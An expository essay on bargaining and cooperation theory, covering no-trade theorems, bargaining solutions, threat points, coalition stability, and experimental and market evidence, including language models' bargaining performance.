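Agents may also disagree about facts, but betting on them need not make the agents better off as a group. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, one trader learns which of two future states will occur while everyone else remains unsure. He sells his claims to corn in the other state, which he knows to be worthless, and uses the money to buy claims to about 133 more units of corn in the state that will occur. His gain comes entirely at the expense of the other traders.

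Milgrom and Stokey (1982) argue in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that a trader hoping to profit from private information would find nobody to trade with if everyone reasoned correctly, because an offer to trade reveals something about what the person making it knows.

In one example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, consider a $1 bet on whether an unknown quantity is 1 or 2. Ann wins if it is 1, and Ben wins if it is 2. There is also a signal that can take five values, and both people know the probability of each combination of signal and quantity.

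| Signal | Probability with quantity 1 | Probability with quantity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can tell only whether the signal is in the group {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Ben can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. If the signal is 3, Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which also gives him a two-thirds chance. If each considers only what they know about the signal, both will take the bet.

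But Ben would refuse if the signal were 1, because he would probably lose. So when Ann knows that the signal is 1 or 2, she should infer from Ben's acceptance that it is 2, which favours him, and refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he knows that it is 4 or 5. Ann can then infer that when she knows the signal is 3 or 4, Ben will accept only if it is 3, where the odds are even. Neither can expect to gain, so anyone even slightly averse to risk will decline.

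Milgrom and Stokey prove a general version of this result for traders who are not risk-seeking and whose starting position is efficient by their prior beliefs. If it is common knowledge that everyone weakly prefers a trade to no trade, everyone is indifferent between the two. The traders must agree on how likely each signal is given the truth. A common prior ensures this, but traders who start with different opinions about the truth can also satisfy the condition if they have already made any bets those opinions justify.

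*Learning and Belief Based Trade* gives the simplest version of the theorem, for risk-averse agents with a common prior. In an equilibrium with trade, each agent would do at least as well as without it. Strictly risk-averse agents would then prefer half of the trade to no trade, so their starting position cannot have been efficient. Koutsougeras and Yannelis (2016), in *A Note on Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, restate the theorem using the definition of efficiency they consider appropriate when information is private.

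Alice and Bob can still trade despite the theorem, because their default is inefficient. But the theorem does imply that agents whose beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type cannot rely on those differences for extra gains. In Treutlein's correlated case, each type thinks it is in the majority, but there is no bet on this that both would accept after reasoning as Ann and Ben did.

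### Bets between agents with different priors

Agents without a common prior can disagree even after taking each other's information into account, and both may then expect to gain from a bet. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about horses. An owner who is convinced that his horse is fastest expects to win $90 by betting on it, which isn't enough to pay for the race. Two such owners expect to win $180 between them, so they can agree to share the cost, even though the race leaves society $95 worse off.

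Disagreement also affects how a lasting compromise should work. Suppose ecologists and welfarists will divide a shared fund of 100 units at the end of the year, and each side has logarithmic utility. The ecologists put the chance of a wet year at 80 per cent, and the welfarists put it at 20 per cent. With equal bargaining weights, the efficient plan gives the ecologists 80 units in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, and the welfarists get the rest. Each side considers this plan as good as getting about 61 units for certain, compared with 50 from an even split.

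Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that this pattern is general. An efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. After an observation, each party's weight is its original weight multiplied by the probability it had assigned to that observation. The plan therefore shifts towards the values of whoever predicted better. If the fund runs for several years and the parties never revise their forecasts, two wet years in a row would give the ecologists 16 times as much weight as the welfarists.

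These gains exist only in the parties' expectations. If the true chance of a wet year is one half, the plan is worth only 40 certain units to each side, and both would have done better with an even split. The side that predicts badly will also want to withdraw after the first year, much like an agent that learns it is type 1. Anyone assessing the gains from such a deal must decide whether to use the parties' beliefs or more accurate ones.

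### What remains open without a common prior

Treutlein considers a common prior unrealistic for evidential cooperation, at least among humans, and asks how agents could do without one. Ex ante agreement would then be harder to define, because agents might disagree about the odds of having each type. An agent that put its chance of becoming type 1 at 80 per cent would expect to lose 0.2 units from the gift contract, while a partner that thought the odds were even would expect to gain 1.

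Agents who already know their types would also have trouble, because each needs to know what the other type believes to work out which deals that type would accept. In the square-root example, the gain was either 23 per cent or 5.4 per cent, depending on the other type's beliefs. An agent can work out which case it is in if there is a common prior. Otherwise it has to guess, and agents who never meet cannot correct each other's guesses.

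Treutlein suggests giving each agent its own prior, as Harsanyi did in extending his theory, or replacing common knowledge with a weaker condition. Under one such condition, everyone is, for example, at least 95 per cent sure of the model, at least 95 per cent sure that everyone else is that sure, and so on. He also asks how much agents would lose if they used different models or settled on different compromises. He expects some of the gains to be lost, but does not know how much or which values would be worst affected.

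## Which compromise is chosen and who would leave it

Two agents can be sure that they would both gain from a deal without knowing which deal to carry out. Alice and Bob had a range of deals that helped them both, each dividing the gains differently. People who can talk settle this by bargaining, but agents who never meet have to arrive at the same answer separately. Even when agents can sign a contract, some might do better in a smaller group.

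### One set of weights for everyone

An agent that wants to serve several parties' aims has to decide how much weight to give each party. Suppose it accepts that one plan is at least as good as another overall whenever it is at least as good for every party. A theorem that goes back to Harsanyi shows that the agent must then maximise some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

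Treutlein's Theorem 6 shows that, under additive separability, separate agents need to choose the same weights. If all agents maximise the same weighted sum, with positive weights, the outcome is efficient. The group's weighted sum is the total of the agents' individual contributions, so it is at its maximum when each agent maximises its own contribution. Any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum further, so no such change is possible.

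The theorem's other half explains why Alice and Bob missed the frontier when they gave Bob's points different weights. An efficient outcome maximises the group's total under some set of weights, and each agent's contribution must maximise that same weighted sum. Each point on a smooth boundary is the best choice for only one ratio of weights, so every agent must use the same ratio.

For example, suppose each of two agents can produce x units for itself and y for the other, as long as x² + y² is at most 1. Without a deal, each produces only for itself and has 1 unit. If both give the two sets of aims equal weight, each ends up with about 1.41. If each instead counts its own aims twice as much as the other's, each produces 0.89 for itself and 0.45 for the other, and ends up with 1.34. They still get 82 per cent of the gain they would make with equal weights, so a modest disagreement about weights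 can leave most of the gain intact.

If the boundary has corners, agents can disagree somewhat about the weights and still choose the same action, because a range of weights leads to each corner. Where the boundary is straight, even agents with the same weights can choose different actions. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and the obvious compromise gives each a total of 1. They can reach it in many ways, such as by each producing half a unit for both. If one agent takes 2 for itself and imposes −1 on the other, expecting the other to do the reverse, but the other splits its unit evenly, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. This leaves the second agent worse off than its default of 0. Treutlein doubts that this would happen often, because the two straight stretches would need exactly the same slope, and an even split is easy to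 guess.

### Equalising variances

In his 2017 paper, Oesterheld proposed choosing the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average, before adding them up. This rule leaves out what each agent would get without a deal, and Treutlein's Example 7 shows why that matters.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
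|---|---|---|---|
| Serves itself | Serves itself | 0 | 0 |
| Serves itself | Takes its alternative | −3 | −1 |
| Helps player 2 | Serves itself | −1 | 3 |
| Helps player 2 | Takes its alternative | −4 | 2 |

Player 1 can give player 2 three units by giving up one, and player 2's alternative to serving itself hurts them both. If we treat the four outcomes as equally likely, the two players' utilities have the same variance, so we can add them without rescaling. The sum is highest, at 2, when player 1 helps and player 2 serves itself. Player 1 then gets −1, but would get 0 without a deal. An agent with an even chance of being either player might accept this compromise, as it would accept the one-sided gift, but an agent that knows it is player 1 will refuse.

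No deal in this example helps both players, but the rule selects the same outcome even when one does. We can add such a deal by giving player 2 a third option, which provides 1.5 units for player 1 and lowers what player 2 produces for itself from 3 to 1. If player 1 helps and player 2 takes this option, they get 0.5 and 1, so both gain. Equalising the variances over the six outcomes still selects −1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2.

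The best case for the rule comes from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They compare several ways of putting different parties' utilities on a common scale, aiming to give every party an "equal say". One alternative to equalising variances is to set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. They define an equal say in two ways, and equalising variances is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both. According to Treutlein's summary of their result, parties with equal variances have equal voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option comes out best. The result depends on strong assumptions of ignorance about what the parties want.

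MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would also object to how Example 7 applies the rule. They equalise variances across all the situations a decision-maker might face, because separate calculations for each situation can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Player 1's loss in one situation might then be offset by a gain in another, but this isn't guaranteed. If the players faced only Example 7, both ways of applying the rule would give the same answer.

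Their argument fits the problem that interests them most, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct, because there is no risk of a theory leaving the compromise. An equal say is not enough to keep player 1 in a compromise with player 2, since player 1 is free to leave.

#### Scaling by power

In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong tried to include the default and the parties' power in the scale. Each party's utility is set at 0 for the default and at 1 for what it would get by controlling all of the other party's decisions. Both parties then maximise the sum of their rescaled utilities. If a galactic republic meets a slug that owns one leaf, the republic has almost nothing to gain from controlling the slug, so rescaling greatly magnifies the republic's utilities. The slug could gain a galaxy, so its utilities shrink to almost nothing, and the republic keeps nearly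 everything.

This rule can also leave a party worse off than its default. Armstrong accepts an outcome of 1/2 for one party and −1/4 for the other, because a party that is equally likely to be on either side expects to gain 1/8. A reader showed in the comments that this defence relies on the symmetry between the two sides. If two parties have linear utility and one owns slightly more than the other, the richer party gets everything. Someone who is equally likely to meet a slightly richer partner or a nearly destitute one therefore has an even chance of losing everything, and otherwise gains only a little. Armstrong replied that he was assuming complete ignorance about whom one might meet.

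*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes joint work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord on scaling each party's utilities separately, but says that the work failed in a certain sense. Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome that benefits everyone and then work out the weights from it. The factor of 1.92 for Bob's points, for example, came from his Nash bargain with Alice.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

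The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, and it leaves no agent worse off than at that point. The scale of each agent's utilities does not affect the choice, because doubling one agent's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest.

Several sets of conditions single out this solution. One set requires efficiency, independence from the choice of scale, equal treatment of the agents, and that removing unchosen outcomes should not change the choice. Terje Lensberg showed in 1988 that another condition can replace the last of these. Under it, if we fix some agents' payoffs at the solution and let the rest renegotiate what remains, they should arrive at the payoffs they already had.

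A model of haggling also supports the Nash solution. Two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that talks break down for good. As that chance shrinks to zero, the agreement rational parties would reach approaches the Nash solution.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain over its default payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible. An agent with a larger possible gain therefore receives more, which the solution's supporters consider fairer.

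#### Two agents against one

The solutions differ when some agents share a value. Suppose agents 1 and 2 want the same thing and agent 3 wants something else. By default, each produces one unit for its own aims, so agents 1 and 2 each benefit from 2 units and agent 3 from 1. Cooperation creates one more unit, which they can divide between the two values.

Each agent could gain at most one unit, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half a unit to each value. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains. If the pair's value receives s, that product is s × s × (1 − s), because both members of the pair gain s. It is largest when s is 2/3.

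| | Agents 1 and 2 each have | Agent 3 has | Surplus for the pair's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 1 | – |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Nash | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2/3 |

(Treutlein's report prints 2.3 for agent 3's payoff under the Nash solution, but it should be about 1.33.)

Treutlein considers this an argument against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If the three agents had wanted three different things, each would have received a third of the surplus, so agents 1 and 2 should not lose influence by agreeing with each other. With 99 agents on one side and one on the other, the Nash solution would give the larger group's value 99 per cent of the surplus, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would still give it half.

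#### Would distant agents choose the same one?

Agents who cannot confer need a Schelling point, an option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it too. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is simple, has many independent justifications, and turned up in more than ten times as many academic papers as its rival when he searched. He admits that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of this difference. The number of papers by human economists is also weak evidence about what distant civilisations would choose. Treutlein himself calls the argument a judgement of psychological plausibility, with no formal analysis behind it.

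Agents who choose the same solution also have to agree on its details. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, for example, depends on what "best possible payoff" means. If it means the best payoff that leaves the other agent no worse off than the default, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob, almost exactly as in the Nash solution. If it means the best of all feasible payoffs, as Treutlein defines it, each spends about 2.02. If Alice used one definition and Bob the other, little would go wrong, because both would still gain.

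A mismatch does more harm when the parties make demands on a single pool of resources. If agents 1 and 2 together insisted on the Nash share of 2/3 and agent 3 insisted on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 1/2, their demands would total 7/6 of the surplus, and they might reach no deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* calls such incompatible demands a bargaining failure. It warns that early artificial general intelligences could fail this way in high-stakes negotiations, because a system can be highly capable in other respects and still bargain badly.

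### Weighting types by how common they are

The two-against-one case makes it important what counts as an agent. When agents don't know one another's types, the same difficulty arises for types. Harsanyi and Selten solved it by giving each type's gain an exponent equal to its prior probability. With types t, payoffs x_t and disagreement payoffs d_t, the solution maximises the product of

(x_t − d_t)^p(t)

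over all types.

We can see what the exponents do in the square-root example where everyone agrees that three quarters of agents are type 1 and a quarter are type 2. With Harsanyi and Selten's weights, type 1 gained 23 per cent and type 2 gained 55 per cent. With equal weights, type 1 would gain only 17 per cent and type 2 92 per cent.

Equal weights would also make the result depend on how types are labelled. Suppose we divide type 1 into three types that differ only in some trivial way, such as the colour of their flags. With equal weights, type 1's gain would count three times in the product, and the bargain would move from 17 and 92 per cent to 23 and 55 per cent, although nobody's values or abilities had changed. Harsanyi and Selten's rule gives each of the three new types a weight of 1/4, which adds up to type 1's original 3/4, so the bargain does not change. Harsanyi and Selten formally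 required that dividing a type in this way leave the bargain unchanged. They also required that if two sets of probabilities lead to the same solution, any mixture of them should too.

They proved their result for two players. Treutlein expects it to extend to his model of many players but does not prove it. The weights also require a common prior, since agents who disagree about how frequent each type is would disagree about the exponents. A type's frequency indicates how many agents would benefit from a deal, not how much they contribute to it.

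### The selfish default and the threat point

Every bargaining solution discussed so far starts from a disagreement point. The natural choice is the selfish default, in which each agent serves its own values. But an agent may be able to get better terms by preparing to do something more harmful to the others if talks fail.

John Nash analysed this possibility in 1953. In his model, each player first chooses what it will do if they don't agree, and the bargain then starts from the resulting payoffs. The threat point is an equilibrium of this first stage, where neither player could get a better bargain by choosing differently.

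Treutlein's Example 60 is a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 can also punish. In each cell of the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without a deal, selfish players both defect and get 3. Starting from there, the Nash solution is for both to cooperate and get 4.

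Now suppose player 2 commits itself to punishing if there is no deal. Player 1's best response is to defect, which leaves player 1 with −3 and player 2 with 2. Starting from this threat point, the Nash solution has player 1 always cooperate while player 2 cooperates only a quarter of the time. Player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 4.75. Player 1 has signed a deal that is worse for it than the 3 it would have had if nobody had ever proposed one. (Treutlein gives player 1's payoff as 5.5, which is the gain over the threat point of −3, so the comparison with 3 has to use 2.5.)

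The threat works only if player 1 believes it. If talks failed and player 1 defected, player 2 would get 2 by punishing and 3 by defecting, so it would have a reason to back down. Treutlein thinks people often cannot make such commitments credible. He also finds it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, in which case the threat point is the wrong baseline for choosing a compromise.

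Threats may matter in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) even though nobody there can issue one. Treutlein thinks they should matter less, but if agents reason about what imaginary bargainers would agree to, they have to decide whether those bargainers make threats. Requiring the deal to be a dependency equilibrium does not settle the question, since Treutlein proves that the deal reached under threat is one.

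### When some would do better alone

In a bargaining game, if one agent refuses, everyone gets the default. Real agents may also be able to leave with some of the others. A compromise is coalitionally stable if no subgroup could leave and make all its members better off. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core.

The Nash solution can be unstable even when everyone gains from it. In Treutlein's Example 64, each of three players can produce 3 units for itself and nothing for the others. Players 1 and 2 can each instead produce 2.5 units apiece for the two of them, or 2 units apiece for all three players. Player 3 can produce only half a unit for each of the others, and would have to give up all 3 of its own units to do so.

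| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish default | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Under the Nash solution, player 3 gains the most and contributes nothing to the others. Players 1 and 2 can each get 5 by ignoring player 3, however player 3 responds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same flaw. The outcome in the last row is stable.

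In ECL, players 1 and 2 could leave without announcing it. Each would give no weight to player 3's aims and take its own choice as evidence that the other was doing the same. If several subgroups were possible, though, each agent would also have to guess which one its counterparts had in mind, which is harder than agreeing on a single compromise for everyone.

A player can gain from including a partner that cannot help it directly. For example, player 1 might be able to help only player 2, player 2 only player 3, and player 3 only player 1. All three can gain if each helps the next, although no two of them could trade alone. This arrangement passes the test for stability because no pair could leave it and have both members do better.

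#### How outsiders respond

Whether a subgroup would do better alone can depend on what the others would do after it left. This did not matter in Example 64, but it decides the result in Example 66. There, players 1 and 2 can each serve themselves, which also benefits player 3. They can instead serve a goal that the two of them share, which does nothing for player 3, or a goal that all three share. Player 3 produces 5 units for itself and has nothing useful to offer the others.

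| Players 1 and 2 serve | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves (selfish default) | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| The goal the two of them share | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| The goal all three share | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Everyone prefers the last row to the default. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each without player 3, so they would leave. Suppose outsiders always fall back on their selfish default. If player 3 left any deal, players 1 and 2 would then return to their defaults, and player 3 would get 15. A stable outcome would therefore have to give player 3 at least 15 without giving players 1 and 2 a reason to leave for 8 each. No feasible outcome does both, so the core is empty.

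That assumption is hard to believe here. If player 3 left, players 1 and 2 would still have good reason to cooperate with each other, and player 3 would get only 5. Once player 3 expects this, the middle row is stable. Player 3 is then 10 units worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and can't do anything about it.

Treutlein considers three assumptions about how outsiders respond when a group leaves. If they respond in the way that hurts the departing group most, leaving is least attractive and the core is as large as it can be, but some outcomes may be stable only because of threats. If they respond selfishly, the core can be empty, as in Example 66. He prefers to assume that outsiders form any efficient groups they like, without making threats, and that those who leave expect whichever of these groupings is worst for them. He proves that a stable outcome then always exists under additive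 separability, but the case without it remains open.

He takes Example 66 as a strong argument against using the selfish default as the disagreement point, because no deal that gives everyone at least the default is stable there. He suggests replacing it with what each player could get alone if the others formed the efficient groups that were worst for that player, and he expects a Nash bargain from that point to be stable. But the bargain is not stable in his own Example 64. Each player could still get 3 alone there, so the disagreement point is unchanged, and the Nash solution still gives players 1 and 2 only 4.33 each, when they could get 5 each as a pair.

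A Nash bargain that starts from a stable outcome is certain to be stable, because it leaves nobody worse off than that outcome. But agents who cannot confer would still face a coordination problem, since they would need to pick the same stable outcome to start from.

### Making threats pay less

Treutlein points to later work on threats, written under the name Diffractor. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains how threats enter one family of bargaining solutions. These solutions base the payoffs on a hypothetical contest in which the players split into two camps, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A player can do well in this contest by hurting the other side, even if it gains nothing itself.

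Suppose a factory owner can make $10 by polluting a river, which would do $100 of damage to a neighbour. Polluting would put the owner $110 ahead of the neighbour. Under the solution for two players who can pay each other, the neighbour would pay half of that difference, $55, to keep the river clean. If polluting made the owner no money, the neighbour would still pay $50.

In 2022, Diffractor proposed a solution called the ROSE value, under which the neighbour would pay only $10 in the first case and nothing in the second. The owner gets back the profit it gives up, and threatening to do more damage would not raise the price. More generally, Diffractor proved that giving each player a button that destroys some of another player's utility does not change the payoffs under the ROSE value, however powerful the buttons are.

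The proposal has gaps that matter for agents who cannot confer. Diffractor showed that it is the only solution with the desired properties in a simple case, where one player acts and the other can only pay. More complicated games can have several ROSE outcomes, so the players would have to bargain again over which to choose. Conditional threats also remain a problem, because "I will hurt you unless you pay" can be hard to tell apart from "I will help you if you pay". The rule can also leave people with little for work they have already done. A baker with a loaf that nobody else wants would get next to nothing for it, so he would need to agree on a price before baking it.

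### The multimatum

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a fair compromise for two parties and a procedure for reaching it. They score a policy for each party by the share of all possible policies that are no better for that party, which avoids the problem of arbitrary scales. A policy that is at least as good for a party as 70 per cent of the possible policies scores 0.7. The compromise is the policy that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible.

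In their example, Julius Caesar and his fellow consul Bibulus must choose a policy between 0 and 1. Caesar wants it as low as possible and Bibulus as high as possible. A policy x therefore scores 1 − x for Caesar and x for Bibulus, and the compromise is 1/2. The compromise stays the same if Bibulus's utility is really the square root of x, because only his ranking of the policies counts.

To reach the compromise, Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or rejects the set and offers another at least as large, from which Caesar has to pick. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.3, Bibulus rejects it and offers everything from 0.7 to 1, so Caesar has to settle for 0.7. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.5, Bibulus can't get more than 0.5 by rejecting it, so he accepts and picks 0.5. Caesar can't do better with any other offer. Echenique and Núñez prove that under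 fairly general conditions, the equilibrium outcomes of this procedure are exactly the compromises they define.

The procedure does not solve the problem of hidden values. Whoever enforces the rules does not need to know what the two sides want, but the two sides need to know each other's preferences, because Caesar has to predict how Bibulus will reply.

The result also depends on how we measure the size of a set. In the consuls' dispute, the compromise is the median policy, so if we decided that the policies below 0.2 made up half of the total, the compromise would move to 0.2. The procedure also doesn't account for what would happen without a deal. If the existing policy were 0.2 and either consul could keep it in place by refusing to take part, Caesar would refuse.

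## What experiments, markets and real compromises show

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem limits how much two selfish traders can gain when neither knows the other's value. In the earlier example, the ceiling was 84 per cent of the full gain. Real bargainers might do worse because they make mistakes, or better because they are more honest than the theory assumes. Researchers have found examples of both.

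### Sealed offers in the laboratory

Economists can measure lost gains in a laboratory because they set the values themselves. They might tell a seller that an object is worth $30 to her and a buyer that it is worth $50 to him, and let each keep the difference between that value and the price. If the two fail to trade, the experimenter knows they have lost $20 between them, but neither of them knows this.

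Radner and Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989) reports eight experiments in which buyers and sellers submitted sealed offers. In theory, this procedure has many equilibria, some far less efficient than others. On the whole, the participants captured a large share of the gains from trade. Their offers resembled the equilibrium in which a trader's offer rises linearly with the trader's value, as in the earlier example where a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4.

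Possajennikov and Saran report that later experiments have usually found the same pattern when both sides' values are spread evenly over a single range. The straight-line equilibrium is then the most efficient, so people who follow it get about as much as selfish traders can.

Possajennikov and Saran's own participants did less well with only two possible values on each side. They did not settle on the efficient equilibrium described earlier, in which a low-value buyer gains nothing by following his equilibrium strategy.

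The experimenters paired people with a new partner in each round. Participants often repeated what had worked before and gradually adjusted towards the best reply to the offers they had seen. A model of this kind of learning fitted the results better than any equilibrium. Asking traders to state their values instead of naming a price led some of them to answer honestly more often, but not often enough to change efficiency.

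### What talking adds

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues let people talk before submitting sealed offers. Talking raised efficiency above the level of any equilibrium, especially when the two sides met face to face. It helped because pairs could agree on a single price that reflected both their values. The seller with a value of 0.3 and the buyer with a value of 0.5, who missed their sale in the earlier example, could agree to offer 0.4 each.

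*Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) compared pairs who talked face to face, pairs who exchanged written messages and pairs who could not communicate. Pairs who could communicate reached about 98 per cent efficiency.

Traders miss far fewer beneficial sales at 98 per cent efficiency than at 84 per cent. In the straight-line equilibrium, which is 84 per cent efficient, they miss 44 per cent of these sales. At 98 per cent efficiency, they miss only about 16 per cent, if values are spread evenly and the missed sales are the least valuable ones, where the buyer's and seller's values differ by less than about 0.08.

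The theorem covers conversation as well as sealed offers, so people who exceed its limit cannot all be the selfish strategists it assumes. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* shows that a small share of honest traders could explain the results. Their presence gives strategic traders a reason to talk less aggressively, because sounding too tough may lose them a good price from an honest partner. Without conversation, honest traders can make trade less efficient, as in the example where they destroyed the efficient equilibrium.

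Honesty also depends on how people have treated each other. In *Trust and Truth*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2009) had pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma and then bargain over an object, with or without communication. Communication greatly improved the bargaining if both had cooperated in the dilemma, but it had no significant effect if one had defected. People who had cooperated with a defector also made more aggressive offers and lied more about what the object was worth to them.

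This makes the 98 per cent figure a poor guide to talks between old enemies, who may have little reason to believe each other. Even among strangers, the benefit may be less reliable than these results suggest. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, a study of bargaining on eBay's German site by Backus, Blake and colleagues, describes the earlier theoretical and experimental evidence on communication as ambivalent.

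### Trading in groups

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 Americans trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of any other colour. In each of nine turns, one player offered chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and the other two decided whether to accept.

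The researchers calculated the largest total gain players could have made with full information if nobody ended up worse off. On average, the groups achieved 60 per cent of this gain with two colours and 54 per cent with four. We can't compare these figures directly with the 84 per cent ceiling for two traders, because some of the loss may come from having only nine turns.

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they cared about fairness. In the two-colour game, swapping one red chip for one green chip amounts to a fixed price of 50 cents for red. If a player who values red at 20 cents gives a red chip to one who values it at 90 cents, the first gains 30 cents from the swap and the second gains 40.

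A one-for-one swap of red and green chips doesn't work for two players who value red at 60 and 90 cents and green at 50, because both prefer red. They could still gain 30 cents each if the first gave the second two red chips for three green ones. Players can easily agree on one-for-one swaps without knowing each other's values, but they miss trades like this one if they make only those swaps.

In *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, Comola and Fafchamps (2025) ran a laboratory market in which players could make several deals while hiding the size of their bids from each other. This bargaining doubled efficiency compared with a market without bargaining. Players still lost some of the gains, partly because some held out for a larger share of a surplus whose size they didn't know.

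### Used cars

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns the values, so researchers have to infer them from the offers people make and accept. Larsen did this in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* for about 265,000 wholesale used-car negotiations, in which the two sides took turns making offers after an ascending auction.

Larsen found that actual bargaining fell short of both full efficiency, where every beneficial sale goes ahead, and the most that any voluntary procedure could achieve when values are hidden.

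Hidden values can explain the gap between the two benchmarks, but any loss beyond that must have another cause. For example, the traders may have been in one of the less efficient equilibria, or their procedure may have given them too much reason to hold out. They also had information that the theorem does not assume, because a buyer's last bid in the auction shows that the car is worth at least that much to him. The theorem therefore explains only part of why these deals failed, and better rules might have let some of them go through.

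Larsen's benchmarks depend on his estimates of what the cars were worth to each side, so they are less certain than those from a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the values.

### Language models as bargainers

Qian and colleagues replayed the human games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that revised their beliefs about the others' values after every acceptance or refusal.

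| Share of the largest possible gain | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With two colours, the differences between people, GPT-4o and the Bayesian agents could easily be due to chance, but the Bayesian agents were clearly ahead in the larger games. They had the advantage of playing among themselves. Each accepted any offer that made it better off rather than holding out for a better one, so a refusal was reliable evidence about its values. GPT-4o did about as well as people by being generous. With two colours, it earned about 15 cents from each accepted offer it made, compared with 61 cents for people. Generosity does not reduce a group's total, but a generous model might do badly against tougher opponents, which this study did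 not test. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five more advanced models. The models that opened with demanding offers, conceded gradually and waited patiently tended to get both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. A demanding offer can lose the sale in a single round of sealed offers, but over several rounds a bargainer can follow it with a more generous one. The researchers also trained two smaller models on examples, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error reversed the drop in deals but lost some of the extra share.

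### When money makes a deal harder

In all these experiments, people bargained over things they were willing to sell. Tomasik notes that people seem to become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers them money for it. He gives holy lands and abortion as familiar examples, and says newer issues such as Iran's nuclear programme can provoke the same reaction. People seem more willing to give way if the other side gives up something sacred in return.

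In standard bargaining theory, adding money to an offer can only make it more attractive to the recipient. Suppose a concession would hurt one side by 5 points and help the other by 20. A payment worth 8 points to the first side should then persuade it to accept. But if the first side finds the payment insulting and loses 10 points from the insult, accepting would leave it 7 points worse off. A larger payment will not help if the insult grows with the amount. An apology or a matching concession that is worth 8 points and causes no offence would still work.

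This matters for some solutions to the problem of hidden values. Two owners with equal shares could settle efficiently because the one who valued the object more could buy out the other. Two groups that both consider a place holy may be unable to do this, even if they own it equally. They can still trade, but they may have to exchange concessions that they value for similar reasons, and such concessions are harder to find and divide than money.

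### Cancelling opposed donations

Ord's example of the two colleagues and their gifts to opposing gun control campaigns goes back to a proposal he made in 2008. He suggested that charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion could take some of the money that would otherwise cancel out and give it to a cause they both supported. Tomasik had heard of couples who both chose not to vote because their votes would cancel out, but he knew of no organisation that had done this with donations, and he suggests several possible reasons why none had.

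The simplest explanation is that nobody has got round to it. Another is that each side overestimates how much its money achieves, or pretends to. Overconfidence alone seems a weak explanation, since the colleagues could still have made their deal if each had thought their own campaign was twice as effective as the other's.

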